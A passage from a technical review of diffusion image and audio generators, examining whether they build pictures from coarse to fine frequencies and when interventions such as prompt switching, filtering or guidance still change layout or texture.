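FLUX.1-dev and SiT follow the frequency order even though they work on latents instead of pixels. They can do so because their latents also have more power at low frequencies, as Rajabi and colleagues note for natural images. However, an autoencoder's designer can partly control how quickly the latents' power falls as frequency rises, which isn't possible with photographs.

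The steepness determines how far apart the bands emerge. Consider a 32 × 32 latent grid, whose waves run from 1 to 16 cycles horizontally or vertically, and suppose that a wave of 4 cycles has a power of 1. On the flow-matching path, a wave reaches an SNR of 1 at these timesteps:

| How power falls with frequency | 1 cycle | 16 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| As 1/f², like typical photographs | t = 0.80 | t = 0.20 |
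| As 1/f | t = 0.67 | t = 0.33 |
| Not at all | t = 0.50 | t = 0.50 |

Latents with flatter spectra have a weaker frequency order, and latents with a completely flat spectrum have none. White noise would then give every frequency in the latents the same signal-to-noise ratio, as EqualSNR does for pixels.

Ning and colleagues propose that the best latents have a spectrum that follows a power law but is flatter than that of images. They use this to explain earlier reports that diffusion models struggle with latents that are too noisy or too smooth. Autoencoders trained to meet their conditions led to better generated images than earlier methods on CelebA and ImageNet. This counts against the idea that a stronger coarse-to-fine order is always better.

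Their other condition is that the decoder should turn low frequencies in the latents into low frequencies in the picture, and high into high. Otherwise, a model could fill in its latents from coarse to fine while the decoded picture changed in some other order. A measurement on latents, such as the one on FLUX.1-dev, therefore shows an order in the picture only to the extent that the decoder preserves it.

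Frequency is a poor guide to the content of RAE's latents. Their grid has 16 × 16 cells with 768 numbers in each, so most of the content is in how the numbers within a cell combine, and little is in how they vary across the grid.

### Sound

A sound recording also has a frequency spectrum, so a diffusion model might generate sound from low pitches to high ones. Two sources appear to disagree about whether audio spectra follow a power law. Dieleman, in *Diffusion is spectral autoregression*, averaged the spectra of clips from GTZAN, a collection of music and speech, and found no power law. The power peaks at around 300 to 400 Hz, near the middle of a piano keyboard, and falls off on both sides. But Falck and colleagues list audio among their examples of data with a Fourier power law, and they seem to have used the same collection.

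Part of the disagreement is about what "power law" means. Dieleman looks for a straight line on a logarithmic plot, or at least for power that always falls as frequency rises. Falck and colleagues describe the property as low frequencies having variances many times larger than high ones. The same recordings can fit the second description but not the first. GTZAN clips contain frequencies up to about 11,000 Hz, so the stretch below the peak, where power rises with frequency, is less than 4 per cent of the range and almost vanishes on a plot with an evenly spaced frequency axis.

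The form of the audio may also matter. Many audio models generate a spectrogram, a picture with time along one side and pitch along the other, rather than the waveform, which is the raw record of air pressure over time. When Dieleman turned the same clips into spectrograms and took the spectra of those, the power law reappeared, so a curve made from spectrograms would look quite different from one made from waveforms. It isn't established which of these differences, in definition, plotting or form, explains the conflict.

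The two forms imply different orders of generation. White noise hides the weakest frequencies of a waveform first and the strongest last. A waveform model should therefore start with the strongest, near 300 to 400 Hz, and work outwards, so a deep bass note would appear later than the middle of a singer's range. Dieleman is unsure whether this makes waveforms harder to generate.

In a spectrogram, "coarse" refers to slow variation across the picture, such as a passage growing louder or the general balance between bass and treble, and not to low pitch. Single notes and sharp drum hits are fine detail. A spectrogram model should therefore go from coarse to fine much as an image model does. Dieleman, who used to object to treating spectrograms as images, suggests that this may be one reason it works so well.

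Both predictions rest on the spectra of recordings. Neither source tests them on the output of a trained audio model.

### What measurement would settle the matter

For images, one experiment could answer most of the open questions. It would measure three things in a single trained model at each noise level, for every frequency band and for the class, mask and edges: the feature information density, the progress of the endpoint estimate in the model's own runs, and the share of restarts that keep the feature. Each chain would run in both directions. If fine bands still peaked late when they came first in the chain, the coarse-to-fine order could not be an artifact of their position in it. If the mask still came before the class in pixels, across several random seeds and with either feature first in the chain, the claim that pixel models settle shape before identity would be well supported.

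For latent models, the experiment would decode each endpoint estimate before splitting it into bands, so that the results describe the image rather than the latent code. Comparing the bands before and after decoding would also show how well the decoder preserves the order.

For sound, a simpler test would be to train the same kind of network on GTZAN waveforms and on spectrograms of the same clips, then track the endpoint estimates. If the noise argument is right, the waveform model will begin near 300 to 400 Hz. If it began with the deepest bass instead, the explanation for the order would have to include something about the network as well as noise and power.

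## Whether building the order into a model improves it

A model can follow a coarse-to-fine order without benefiting from it. The order might improve images or make training easier, or it might only be a consequence of how white noise affects the spectrum of photographs. Several teams have built methods that exploit the order or make it stricter, but these only partly test whether it helps, since such a method can work just because the order exists. Showing that the order itself helps requires a comparison with a model that lacks it, and few of these studies include one.

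### Skipping frequencies that are still noise

Xiao, Chao and colleagues, who wrote *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation*, save computation by running the early steps on a smaller grid. For this they need a rule for when each frequency starts to matter. Because the velocity is the noise minus the image, the best prediction for a wave that is almost entirely noise is nearly the noise itself. The wave becomes active when the average squared difference between the two exceeds a tolerance δ. For a Gaussian wave with power P, this happens at

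$$t_{\text{active}} = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{\dfrac{\delta}{P\,(1+P-\delta)}}}$$

A wave is inactive while the Wiener filter would keep less than δ/(1+P) of it. With the default δ of 0.01, a wave becomes active by the time the filter keeps 1 per cent of it, long before its SNR reaches 1.

Xiao and colleagues measured the latents that FLUX.1-dev uses on 100,000 images and fitted a power of about 204/f^1.92. The formula then gives these timesteps:

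| Frequency (cycles) | Active, δ = 0.001 | Active, δ = 0.01 | Active, δ = 0.05 | SNR reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | t = 0.98 | t = 0.93 | t = 0.86 | t = 0.50 |
| 32 | t = 0.95 | t = 0.85 | t = 0.72 | t = 0.34 |
| 64 | t = 0.90 | t = 0.73 | t = 0.55 | t = 0.21 |

The latent grid for a 1024 × 1024 image has 128 × 128 cells. The method starts on a 64 × 64 grid, which can hold waves of up to 32 cycles, and stays there until t = 0.85. It then keeps those waves, adds the finer ones as pure noise of the right strength, and continues on the full grid. It also relabels the timestep from 0.85 to 0.92, in line with the factor of four in SNR that Hwang and colleagues used to link resolutions. A version with three grid sizes starts at 32 × 32.

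To test the rule without changing the grid, Xiao and colleagues ran a model at full resolution and overwrote every inactive wave with its starting noise at each step. With the tolerance δ between 0.0001 and 0.001, they saw almost no difference from a normal run. At about 0.05, the pictures became blurry. Larger values did more damage, including ghost outlines and a misspelled sign on a school bus.

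The replacements were harmless, which supports the frequency account, although the comparison was by eye. They show that the network doesn't need to work on fine waves early. It may still do some of this work, and the replacements could be harmless because it rebuilds the lost detail later from the coarse waves.

The blur at 0.05 is harder to explain. In the Gaussian solution, a wave overwritten up to that point would end up only about 2 per cent too weak, too little to notice. Real networks therefore seem to use fine waves earlier than the Gaussian formula suggests. One likely reason is that they combine weak evidence from many waves, as they would have to in order to form letters.

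The next table shows what the method saves on FLUX.1-dev. ImageReward predicts human preference, and GenEval checks whether a picture contains what the prompt describes. Higher scores are better for both.

| Version | Speed-up | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, 50 steps | 1× | 1.095 | 0.698 |
| Two sizes, 40 steps | 1.66× | 1.049 | 0.654 |
| Full size, 10 steps | 4.84× | 0.981 | 0.647 |
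| Two sizes, 12 steps | 5.77× | 1.059 | 0.655 |
| Full size, 7 steps | 6.62× | 0.920 | 0.583 |
| Three sizes, 10 steps | 7.09× | 1.015 | 0.637 |

At high speeds, growing the grid gives clearly better results than taking fewer steps at full size. It also does better on the video model Wan 2.1 at about double speed, with an image-quality score of 0.611, compared with 0.571 for half the steps and 0.613 for the full run.

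The growing grid isn't better on every model. On the text-to-image model Z-Image, 32 full-size steps ran at a similar speed and scored higher on ImageReward (0.957 against 0.904). On PixelGen, which works in pixels, 13 full-size steps were faster and also scored higher. Xiao and colleagues say this is because PixelGen doesn't generate good 256 × 256 pictures to begin with. After a short round of fine-tuning, their method did better on most measures, but the full-size models with fewer steps didn't get this training.

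These results show that the coarse-to-fine order is reliable enough to save computation in large models. They can't show that the order improves images, because every version compared follows it. An EqualSNR model could not save computation this way, because its frequencies all emerge together.

### Noise levels chosen for each image

Esteves and Makadia use the frequency account to decide the range of noise levels an image needs, since steps outside it would be wasted. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, their rule starts generation where even the strongest wave has an SNR of 0.01 and ends it where the weakest has an SNR of 100.

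The theory predicts the range of useful noise levels better than it predicts how to divide the steps among them. Esteves and Makadia tried giving every frequency an equal share of the steps, which favours light noise because most frequencies have little power, and giving each a share in proportion to its power, which favours heavy noise. On ImageNet at 256 × 256, these schedules had FID scores of 5.16 and 5.18. Averaging the two is a heuristic, but it gave the 1.42 reported earlier, compared with 1.68 for the standard schedule.

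They also tested how much of the gain comes from choosing noise levels for each image separately. A fixed schedule, the median over many training images, scored 1.61, so most of the improvement disappears when every image gets the same noise levels.

Some of the gain may come from extra information, because the network also receives the highest and lowest log-SNR of each image's schedule. Without these two numbers, the score was 1.58. They describe the image's spectrum, so the model in effect picks a small summary of the picture before generating it. When Esteves and Makadia changed the summary to put more power in the high frequencies, the same starting noise produced a picture with more texture. Giving the same two numbers to a model with a fixed schedule would show how much of the gain they account for.

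A version that uses more computation per step improves less, from 1.37 to 1.32. On text-to-image generation at 512 × 512, FID improved from 7.56 with 160 steps to 7.08 with 96. Both models in each comparison use white noise and go from coarse to fine, so the experiment tests how to pace that order but not whether a model needs it.

### Hiding the noisy frequencies from the network

In *Show the Signal, Hide the Noise*, Fan, Diao and colleagues (2026) argue that a standard network wastes capacity on frequencies with no usable signal. They measured the error of a trained JiT model in each frequency band. The network had learned something about images only at low frequencies, in a range that widened as the noise fell. At high frequencies in heavy noise, its output followed a simple formula that requires no knowledge of images. At fairly high frequencies in light noise, it did no better than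 always outputting zero.

Spectral Forcing filters the network's input. The filter passes the lowest 5 per cent of the frequency range at t = 1, about half at t = 0.5 and everything at t = 0. It leaves the noising process, the loss and the sampler unchanged, and adds about 0.5 per cent to the computation.

The benefit depends on how the network divides up the image. JiT cuts each picture into square patches and treats each patch as one token, so larger patches mean fewer tokens. These are the FID scores on 256 × 256 ImageNet pictures:

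| Parameters | Tokens | Passes through the data | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 64 | 15 | 114.03 | 100.78 |
| 130 million | 64 | 60 | 44.68 | 42.92 |
| 130 million | 64 | 200 | 25.29 | 24.91 |
| 700 million | 64 | 60 | 24.19 | 20.68 |
| 700 million | 64 | 120 | 16.46 | 15.15 |
| 130 million | 256 | 60 | 21.76 | 21.29 |
| 130 million | 16 | 60 | 84.50 | 84.69 |

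The filter helps with 64 tokens and makes little difference with 256 or 16. The gain with 64 tokens shrinks as training continues, so a large part of it comes from faster learning, but the large model still has a sizeable gain after 120 passes.

Wasted capacity may not explain the gain. If it did, the smaller network should benefit most, since it has less capacity to spare, but after 60 passes the gain was 3.9 per cent for the smaller network and 14.5 per cent for the larger one. A test with small synthetic pictures also fits this explanation poorly. In that test the filter helped most with the finest patches and hurt with the coarsest, whereas on ImageNet it lost its benefit when the patches became finer.

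Whether filtering helps also depends on the type of image. On synthetic pictures with a power-law spectrum, a filter that followed the theoretical cut-off lowered an error score from 26.2 to 16.5, though the unfiltered model did better in longer runs. The same filter raised the error from 26.8 to 40.9 on pictures of sharp-edged rectangles. Edges depend on many high frequencies acting together, so this is probably the same weakness of frequency thresholds that appeared in Xiao and colleagues' blurred pictures.

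Fan and colleagues also compared the filter with stricter ways of imposing the order, using the small model with 64 tokens. Replacing the usual noise with progressive blurring gave an FID of 60.75, and running the model on cosine waves, as in DCTdiff, gave 50.12, both worse than the plain model's 44.68. The comparison covers only one model size and training length, but its results are consistent with the poor scores of Rissanen and colleagues' deblurring model.

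### One network for layout and another for detail

Some models use different networks for different parts of the denoising run, as the image generator eDiff-I did in 2022. Wan 2.2, a video generator released in July 2025, has two networks of about 14 billion parameters each. According to Wan-AI's documentation for the model, *Wan2.2 T2V A14B*, one network handles the early, noisy steps and focuses on overall layout, while the other refines details in the later steps. Only one network runs at a time, so the second increases the model's size but adds little computation per step.

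The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) determines when the model switches, but the documentation is unclear about the exact point. The documentation gives half the minimum SNR, which a run never reaches because the SNR starts at its minimum and rises. *Mixture of Video Experts*, a news article about the model, instead gives the step at which the proportion of noise has fallen by half.

Wan-AI compared the loss on held-out data of four combinations: the older Wan 2.1 network alone, Wan 2.1 with the new network for heavy noise, Wan 2.1 with the new network for light noise, and the two new networks together. The two new networks together had the lowest loss. However, they were trained on 66 per cent more images and 83 per cent more videos than Wan 2.1, and *Mixture of Video Experts* lists other differences in training as undisclosed. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of dividing the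 denoising between two networks from that of the extra data.

A fair test would train a single network and a pair of networks, one for heavy noise and one for light noise, on the same videos. Even if the pair did clearly better, that would be weak evidence that the coarse-to-fine order was the reason. Removing heavy noise is a different task from removing light noise under any forward process, including EqualSNR, so specialized networks could help even in a model with no frequency order.

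### Generating low frequencies first by design

*FREPix* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps diffusion but makes the order explicit. It splits each picture into a half-size copy and the detail it lacks, and gives the two parts separate noise schedules. One network predicts the clean copy, and a second uses that prediction to fill in the detail. The model reached an FID of 1.91 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 and 2.38 at 512 × 512, which is competitive for a model that works in pixels. It also has a new loss and two extra training objectives, including LPIPS, so these scores don't measure the effect of the order alone.

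Other teams used autoregressive models instead of diffusion to generate frequencies in sequence. *Spectral Autoregressive Visual Generation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes SpectralAR, which represents a 256 × 256 picture as 64 tokens. During training, the decoder reconstructs a blurred version of the picture from the first few tokens and sharper versions as it receives more. Each of the first 32 tokens extends the frequency range by one step, and each of the last 16 extends it by twelve, so coarse structure gets most of the tokens. A transformer then learns to predict the tokens one by one.

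With 310 million parameters, SpectralAR reached an FID of 3.02 on ImageNet. The starting point was TiTok, an earlier method that also uses 64 tokens but trains them only to reconstruct the whole picture. Yuanhui Huang and colleagues added their changes one at a time:

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| TiTok tokens, no frequency order | 6.30 |
| Tokens trained to add frequencies in order | 5.64 |
| Earlier tokens can't use information from later ones | 3.49 |
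| More tokens for low frequencies | 3.02 |

This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing models with and without the order, and the order does help. But the biggest gain comes from preventing earlier tokens from depending on later ones, which suits any model that predicts tokens in sequence, whether from coarse to fine or from fine to coarse. Yuanhui Huang and colleagues did not report a version with the frequencies reversed.

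They also argue that spectral sequences are easier to predict. In sequences of small photographs running from blurred to sharp, each picture had an average correlation of 0.96 with the ones before it, compared with 0.45 for image patches read row by row. The first figure is high partly by construction, because each sharper picture contains all the frequencies of the blurrier one.

A separate team, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), built *NFIG*, which generates a whole frequency band at each of ten steps, using 680 tokens in total. The bands divide up an encoder's features, not the pixels. Their model, also with 310 million parameters, has an FID of 2.81. They compare it with VAR, a 2024 model that generates a picture as a series of larger and larger grids. They list an FID of 3.55 for a VAR model of the same size and 2.95 for one twice as large. The SpectralAR paper gives 3.30 and 2.57 for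 what appear to be the same two models, which would still put NFIG ahead of the smaller VAR but behind the larger one.

NFIG and VAR are both versions of coarse-to-fine generation, so comparing them doesn't show whether the order itself helps. The tests of NFIG's separate parts don't isolate the effect of the order either. NFIG's score improved from 9.7 to 6.83 when the model sampled only from likely tokens, and to 2.81 with guidance, but both are general-purpose sampling techniques.

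Pan and colleagues point out that VAR reported better images than models that generate from left to right, row by row. Those models must finish the top of a picture before starting the bottom, so almost any order that starts with the whole picture might do better. VAR's result therefore does not establish that coarse-to-fine is the best order.

### The comparison still missing

Falck and colleagues' EqualSNR models performed nearly as well as standard diffusion on images of up to 128 × 128 pixels, so small images don't seem to need the frequency order. This is compatible with the successes above, because a method can exploit the order that white noise produces even if different noise would have led to equally good images.

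Results on small images may also not hold for large ones. If power falls as 1/f², the broadest wave in a 128-pixel picture has about 4,000 times the power of the finest horizontal wave, and in a 1024-pixel picture the ratio is about 260,000. Removing the order is a much bigger change at that size, so it could help or hurt more than it does on CIFAR-10.

The missing experiment would train one kind of pixel model on large pictures and vary only the strength of the order. Noise with the power

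$$N(f) = P(f)^{\,1-a}$$

would do this. As in Gerdes and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a sets the strength of the order, from EqualSNR at a = 0, which they did not test, to white noise at a = 1 and stricter orders beyond. Each version would need the same network, the same weight on each frequency in the loss and its own tuned schedule, since differences in loss and schedule make Falck and colleagues' results hard to interpret.

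If image quality hardly changed between a = 0 and a = 1, the order would be a by-product with little effect on quality. If quality clearly peaked at a = 1 or above, the order would improve it. The experiment should also record the computation needed to reach a given quality, because the ordered versions could save computation by running their first steps on a small grid.

For autoregressive models, the equivalent test would be to train SpectralAR with its frequency bands in reverse order and everything else unchanged. If the reversed model also scored about 3, the benefit would come from having a consistent order, whichever way it runs.

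## When an intervention can still change layout, style or texture

The order in which features appear roughly predicts when an intervention can change them. Moving an object usually requires intervening early, and a change near the end affects only fine detail. But a feature can remain changeable long after it becomes visible, and some edits fail if made too early. How well the order predicts the right time depends on the kind of intervention.

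### What a fair test keeps constant

The basic experiment is to generate an image twice from the same starting noise. In the second run, one thing, such as the prompt, is changed during only one window of steps. Moving that window from the noisy end of the run to the clean end shows when the change has an effect.

This measures timing only if the change stays the same as the window moves, which is hard to arrange. For instance, Wang and Vastola's perturbation formula gives different results for a change of fixed size and a change that is a fixed fraction of the noise. A fixed addition to the network's activations has a similar problem, because the activations also vary from step to step. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) compares steering methods at equal levels of distortion. A timing experiment could similarly adjust the strength in each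 window until the image changes by the same total amount.

The experiment also needs to measure layout and texture separately, because a single similarity score falls both when a dog moves across the picture and when its fur turns to wool. Comparing object outlines in the two images measures layout, and comparing surfaces inside the areas that belong to the same object in both images measures texture.

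Few published experiments meet all these conditions.

### Changing the prompt partway through

Balaji, Nah and colleagues (2022), in *eDiff-I*, ran an early version of this test on a text-to-image model. They switched prompts partway through a run and varied when they did so. When the second prompt covered only the last 7 per cent of the steps, it had no visible effect. At 30 per cent, both prompts influenced the picture, with a lion and honey replacing the lemur and cards of the first. At 60 per cent, the second prompt overrode the first, so the main subject could still change after 40 per cent of the steps.

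Balaji and colleagues used a single pair of prompts for the demonstration and judged the pictures by eye. They also examined the network's attention maps, which show how much each part of the image draws on each word. The network relied heavily on the text when the noise was strong and mostly on the image when the noise was weak.

eDiff-I concluded that a single network might not handle both high and low noise well. It first trained one network on all noise levels, then split it into copies and trained each copy further on its own range. Only one copy runs at each step, as in the later video model Wan 2.2. The paper reports that using these specialized copies improved the match between images and prompts.

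### Removing the prompt

In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) removed the prompt for the last part of the run instead of replacing it. They generated 30,000 images in each condition and used CLIP to score their similarity to images from normal runs. A score of 1 means that CLIP detects no difference. They ran DDIM, the standard deterministic sampler, for 50 steps and the faster DPM-Solver for 25.

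| Final share of steps without text | Stable Diffusion 1.5, DDIM | Stable Diffusion 2.1, DDIM | PixArt-α, DDIM | PixArt-α, DPM-Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 40% | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.935 | 0.993 |
| 60% | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.744 | 0.911 |
| 80% | 0.838 | 0.902 | 0.643 | 0.648 |
| 100% | 0.539 | 0.550 | 0.522 | 0.625 |

Images generated with no text still score above 0.5, so a score of 0.838 doesn't mean that the images are 84 per cent the same. On a scale from the no-text score to 1, Stable Diffusion 1.5 keeps 94 per cent of the similarity when the text is removed after the first 40 per cent of the steps, and 65 per cent when it is removed after the first 20 per cent. In this model, the text hardly matters after the first 40 per cent of the steps, and removing it then makes generation 27 per cent faster.

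PixArt-α, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, needs the text for longer. With DDIM, it keeps only 46 per cent of the similarity when the last 60 per cent of the steps have no text. It does much better with DPM-Solver. DDIM may suit this model badly, since the images it produces with DDIM are worse even when every step uses the text (FID 22.7, compared with 18.7 for DPM-Solver).

Removing the text also turns off classifier-free guidance, so the table shows the combined effect of losing both. CLIP mainly compares what pictures contain, so these scores are poor evidence about layout or texture separately.

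A model that no longer needs its prompt might still respond to a new one. Yi and colleagues also tested this with Stable Diffusion, whose text encoder processes a prompt from left to right and fills the unused positions with an end-of-text marker. Each marker's encoding therefore reflects the whole prompt. When they combined the words of one prompt with the markers of another, such as "a brown chair" with the markers from "a blue bird", the object usually came from the markers, though a colour could still come from the words.

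They then used the borrowed markers only in the noisiest steps and restored the correct ones for the rest. As they shortened this early stage, the match with the borrowed prompt declined only slightly until the borrowed markers were limited to the first few steps. So in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a short early exposure to the wrong prompt can determine the object, even when many later steps use the right one.

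That is hard to reconcile with eDiff-I, where a second prompt took over after 40 per cent of the steps. But that result is a single example from a different model with different text encoders, and 40 per cent of the steps may not correspond to the same amount of noise in both models.

### Filtering out low frequencies

Prompts can affect every scale of an image at once. In *Dynamic Frequency Modulation for Controllable Text-driven Image Generation* (2026), Shi, Zhao and colleagues tested coarse structure more directly by filtering the noisy state. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 15 steps and suppressed low frequencies during steps 1 to 5, 6 to 10 or 11 to 15, using nine prompts of the form "a photo of a guitar" and 1,000 random seeds for each prompt.

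Filtering in the first five steps changed the final images most, and filtering in the last five changed them least. In the example images, early filtering altered the overall structure, while late filtering preserved it and mainly altered fine texture. This fits the frequency account, but the evidence that layout and texture are affected separately comes only from these examples, because the three numerical measures compare overall similarity.

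The early result may also exaggerate the role of low frequencies. In the first steps, the state is nearly all noise, with power at every frequency. Removing the low frequencies gives the network an input unlike any it saw in training, which could itself damage the picture. Replacing them with fresh noise would be a fairer test.

The late result must depend on the strength of the filter. Removing every low frequency just before the last step would erase the large areas of light and dark, and no later step could restore them. The filter was presumably mild or narrow enough to avoid this, so the experiment shows only that the layout can survive some late filtering.

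Shi and colleagues also developed an editing method that replaces low frequencies instead of deleting them. It runs the old and new prompts side by side. At each step, it mixes some of the low frequencies from the old prompt's run into the new one, so that the new picture keeps the old layout. The weight given to the old run follows a bell curve centred on the lowest frequency, and it shrinks to about 37 per cent of its starting value as denoising proceeds.

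They varied the width of this curve on 700 pairs of prompts. The table gives its standard deviation as a share of the frequency range:

| Width of the curve | Change in structure (lower is better) | Match with the new prompt (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 41.1 | 27.1 |
| 8% | 33.5 | 26.6 |
| 12% | 28.4 | 26.3 |

A wider curve preserves more of the old structure but makes the picture follow the new prompt slightly less closely. These runs varied the frequencies but not the timing, so they support the link between low frequencies and layout without showing when the layout becomes fixed.

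### Changing the starting noise

The earliest possible intervention is to change the starting noise, before the first denoising step. *A Noise is Worth Diffusion Guidance* (2024) presents a network that adjusts this noise so that Stable Diffusion 2.1 can make good images without guidance. The adjustment is small and mostly affects low frequencies.

To find out which part of the adjustment matters, the researchers divided the frequency range into ten equal bands and copied one band at a time from the adjusted noise into the original. Only copying the lowest band reproduced the adjusted noise's image, and even the lowest 3 per cent of the range was enough. The two noises are nearly identical at the other frequencies, so copying those could hardly change anything.

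A second, more informative experiment kept only the lowest 10 to 20 per cent of the adjusted noise's frequency range and replaced the rest with fresh random noise. The model still produced essentially the same picture, and the new high frequencies seemed to add details. Keeping only the high frequencies did not preserve the picture. The lowest tenth of the range contains only 1 or 2 per cent of the wave patterns, so a very small part of the noise can determine the layout.

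However, adjusted noise, unlike ordinary noise, contains a faint sketch that fits a particular prompt, so the experiment can't show how strongly the low frequencies of ordinary noise determine a layout. Wang and Vastola's Gaussian solution does predict that they have a large influence.

The researchers also adjusted noise for a picture of a lion and then denoised it with other prompts. With an empty prompt, the model still produced a cat-like animal. With a prompt for a tiger, it drew a tiger in the lion's layout. A prompt for a laptop on a desk gave an incoherent picture without guidance, but with guidance the model drew a laptop that didn't follow the lion's layout. Strong enough guidance toward a prompt can therefore override a layout that is present before the first step.

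### Editing the network's internal features

Tinaz and colleagues edited features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the network's activations, and could move objects early in a run but not late. They also used this method to change an image's style, strengthening features linked to cartoons, paintings or beach scenes across the entire image, using 1,000 prompts. They counted an edit as a success if it brought the image any closer to the target style, as measured by CLIP.

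| Stage | Timesteps | Successful style edits | Average gain in CLIP match | Change in the image (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | t = 1 to 0.6 | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | t = 0.6 to 0.2 | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | t = 0.2 to 0 | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

An edit with a random effect would count as a success about half the time, so the early and final success rates overstate how well those edits worked. The average gain shows the difference between stages better, and is about three times as large in the middle stage as in the other two. The early edits changed the pictures most, but mainly by rearranging the composition. The final edits made small changes to texture.

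These comparisons are fairer than the ones for moving objects because the style edits had almost the same strength at every stage (8, 10 and 10), whereas the strengths for moving objects differed by up to a factor of ten. In the early and final stages, edits to the cartoon feature failed across a wide range of strengths. However, the final stage covers half as many timesteps as each of the others, so its edits had less time to act.

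The order in which features appear does not explain why the early style edits failed. If style forms after layout, an early edit should still be able to influence it. In the Gaussian solution, for instance, a change at the start can affect every feature.

One possible reason is that the early edits used the wrong features. Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each stage and matched features between stages by how similar their associated words were. An early feature labelled "cartoon" might therefore have little to do with the cartoon look. The early features were also less specific. The words associated with a single feature had an average similarity score of 0.588 in the early stage and 0.664 in the final one.

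*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* gives some evidence that features can carry over between steps. In steering tests on 296 pairs of prompts, a set of features learned only from the first timestep and reused throughout the run did about as well as sets learned separately for each timestep. Reusing one set of features in every window would help Tinaz and colleagues' experiment better isolate the effect of timing.

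"Style" also covers several features. Handke and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 determines early, at high noise, whether a picture is black and white. Removing colour changes large areas in the same way, while a cartoon look depends more on clean outlines and smooth surfaces. The two may therefore respond to edits at different steps.

Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, used a similar autoencoder on PixArt-α. It covers all timesteps and adjusts the scale and offset of the activations at each one. They found that the features change abruptly around the step at which contours form. Their edits removed the ornament from a Rococo building, made a boy look older and turned buildings to face another way. They did not compare the same edit at different stages, so the abrupt change shows only when contours form. Contours may still respond to edits well after that.

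### Guidance only at middle noise levels

Classifier-free guidance works by exaggerating the difference between what the network predicts with a prompt and without one. If w is the guidance weight, the guided endpoint estimate is

$$\hat{x}_{0,\text{guided}} = w\,\hat{x}_{0,\text{prompt}} + (1-w)\,\hat{x}_{0,\text{no prompt}}$$

At a guidance weight of w = 1, the result is the ordinary estimate for the prompt. At w = 2, the result is twice as far from the estimate without the prompt, in the same direction. Most models use the same weight at every step.

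Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, turned guidance on only between two noise levels. They searched for the best interval and weight on 512 × 512 ImageNet pictures. The noise levels below are standard deviations for a process that adds noise without shrinking the image:

| Model | FID, guidance throughout | FID, guidance in an interval | Noise levels with guidance |
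|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 2.23 | 1.68 | 2.90 to 0.28 |
| EDM2-XXL | 1.81 | 1.40 | 1.61 to 0.19 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 3.04 | 2.40 | 1.02 to 0.34 |

For EDM2-XXL, the guidance interval covers 6 of the 32 steps. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that guidance at high noise pushes the images for each prompt towards a few similar ones. At middle noise levels it makes images crisper, and at low noise it has little effect.

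The best interval depends on how quality is measured. Replacing FID with a similar measure based on DINOv2 features moved the best interval for EDM2-XXL to noise levels between 0.60 and 5.00.

They also applied the method to Stable Diffusion XL, with guidance between noise levels of 5.42 and 0.28. If the clean latents have a variance of 1, this corresponds to about t = 0.84 to 0.22 on the flow-matching path. Within that interval, a higher guidance weight made details clearer and left the colours and composition unchanged. Like the successful style edits, this mid-run change affects the look of a picture much more than its layout.

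*A Noise is Worth Diffusion Guidance* is more positive about early guidance, arguing that Stable Diffusion 2.1 fails to form a coherent layout without guidance, and that guidance helps by supplying suitable low frequencies in the first steps. Guidance improved that model's FID from 42.7 to 13.4. The two papers agree that early guidance affects layout, but they emphasise different results. Early guidance makes layouts less varied and may also make them more plausible. The loss of variety may be worth accepting in a model that makes poor images without guidance.

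Some newer models don't allow this choice in the same form. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) explains that FLUX.1-dev was trained to imitate guided outputs and runs only one pass per step. Users therefore have no separate pass without the prompt to switch off outside the chosen interval.

### Why a null result at one step proves little

Part of a network may matter even if turning it off at one step hardly changes the picture. The experiments above suggest several other explanations for such a small change.

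An intervention may fail because it is made too late or too early. Someone who changed the prompt only in the last 7 per cent of eDiff-I's steps would wrongly conclude that the prompt has no effect on the image. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the start of a run seems to be too early to intervene on cartoon features.

The network may also carry the same information by another route. Tinaz and colleagues edited the middle of a U-Net, where skip connections carry information around the edited layer, and they left the pass without the prompt unedited. They suspect this is why their early edits to object positions needed such high strength.

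An effect may build up over many steps. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues switched guidance on or off at one step at a time, and these tests consistently underestimated the harm guidance does. Adding up single-step results would therefore give the wrong estimate of its effect across the whole run.

A large change in the picture early in a run doesn't show that the edited feature controls layout, because many kinds of disturbance will rearrange the picture at that stage. A random change of the same size as the edit is a useful control. For a null result, the best control is a different intervention that does work in the same window, since it shows that the picture could still have changed.

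### Why step numbers do not transfer

A finding such as "layout is fixed after step 20" applies only to one noise schedule. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* describes a 40-step run of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the linear path. If the steps are evenly spaced, step 20 is at t = 0.5. Now suppose that someone shifts the schedule with the formula

$$t' = \frac{3t}{1+2t}$$

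At t = 0.5, this gives t′ = 1.5/2 = 0.75. The start and end of the run stay where they were, but the halfway step is now much noisier. The size of the change is easier to see in the ratio of noise to image:

$$\frac{t'}{1-t'} = \frac{3t}{(1+2t)-3t} = 3\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The shift triples the amplitude of the noise relative to the image at every step, which divides the SNR by nine:

| Steps completed, of 40 | t without shift | SNR without shift | t with shift | SNR with shift |
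|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
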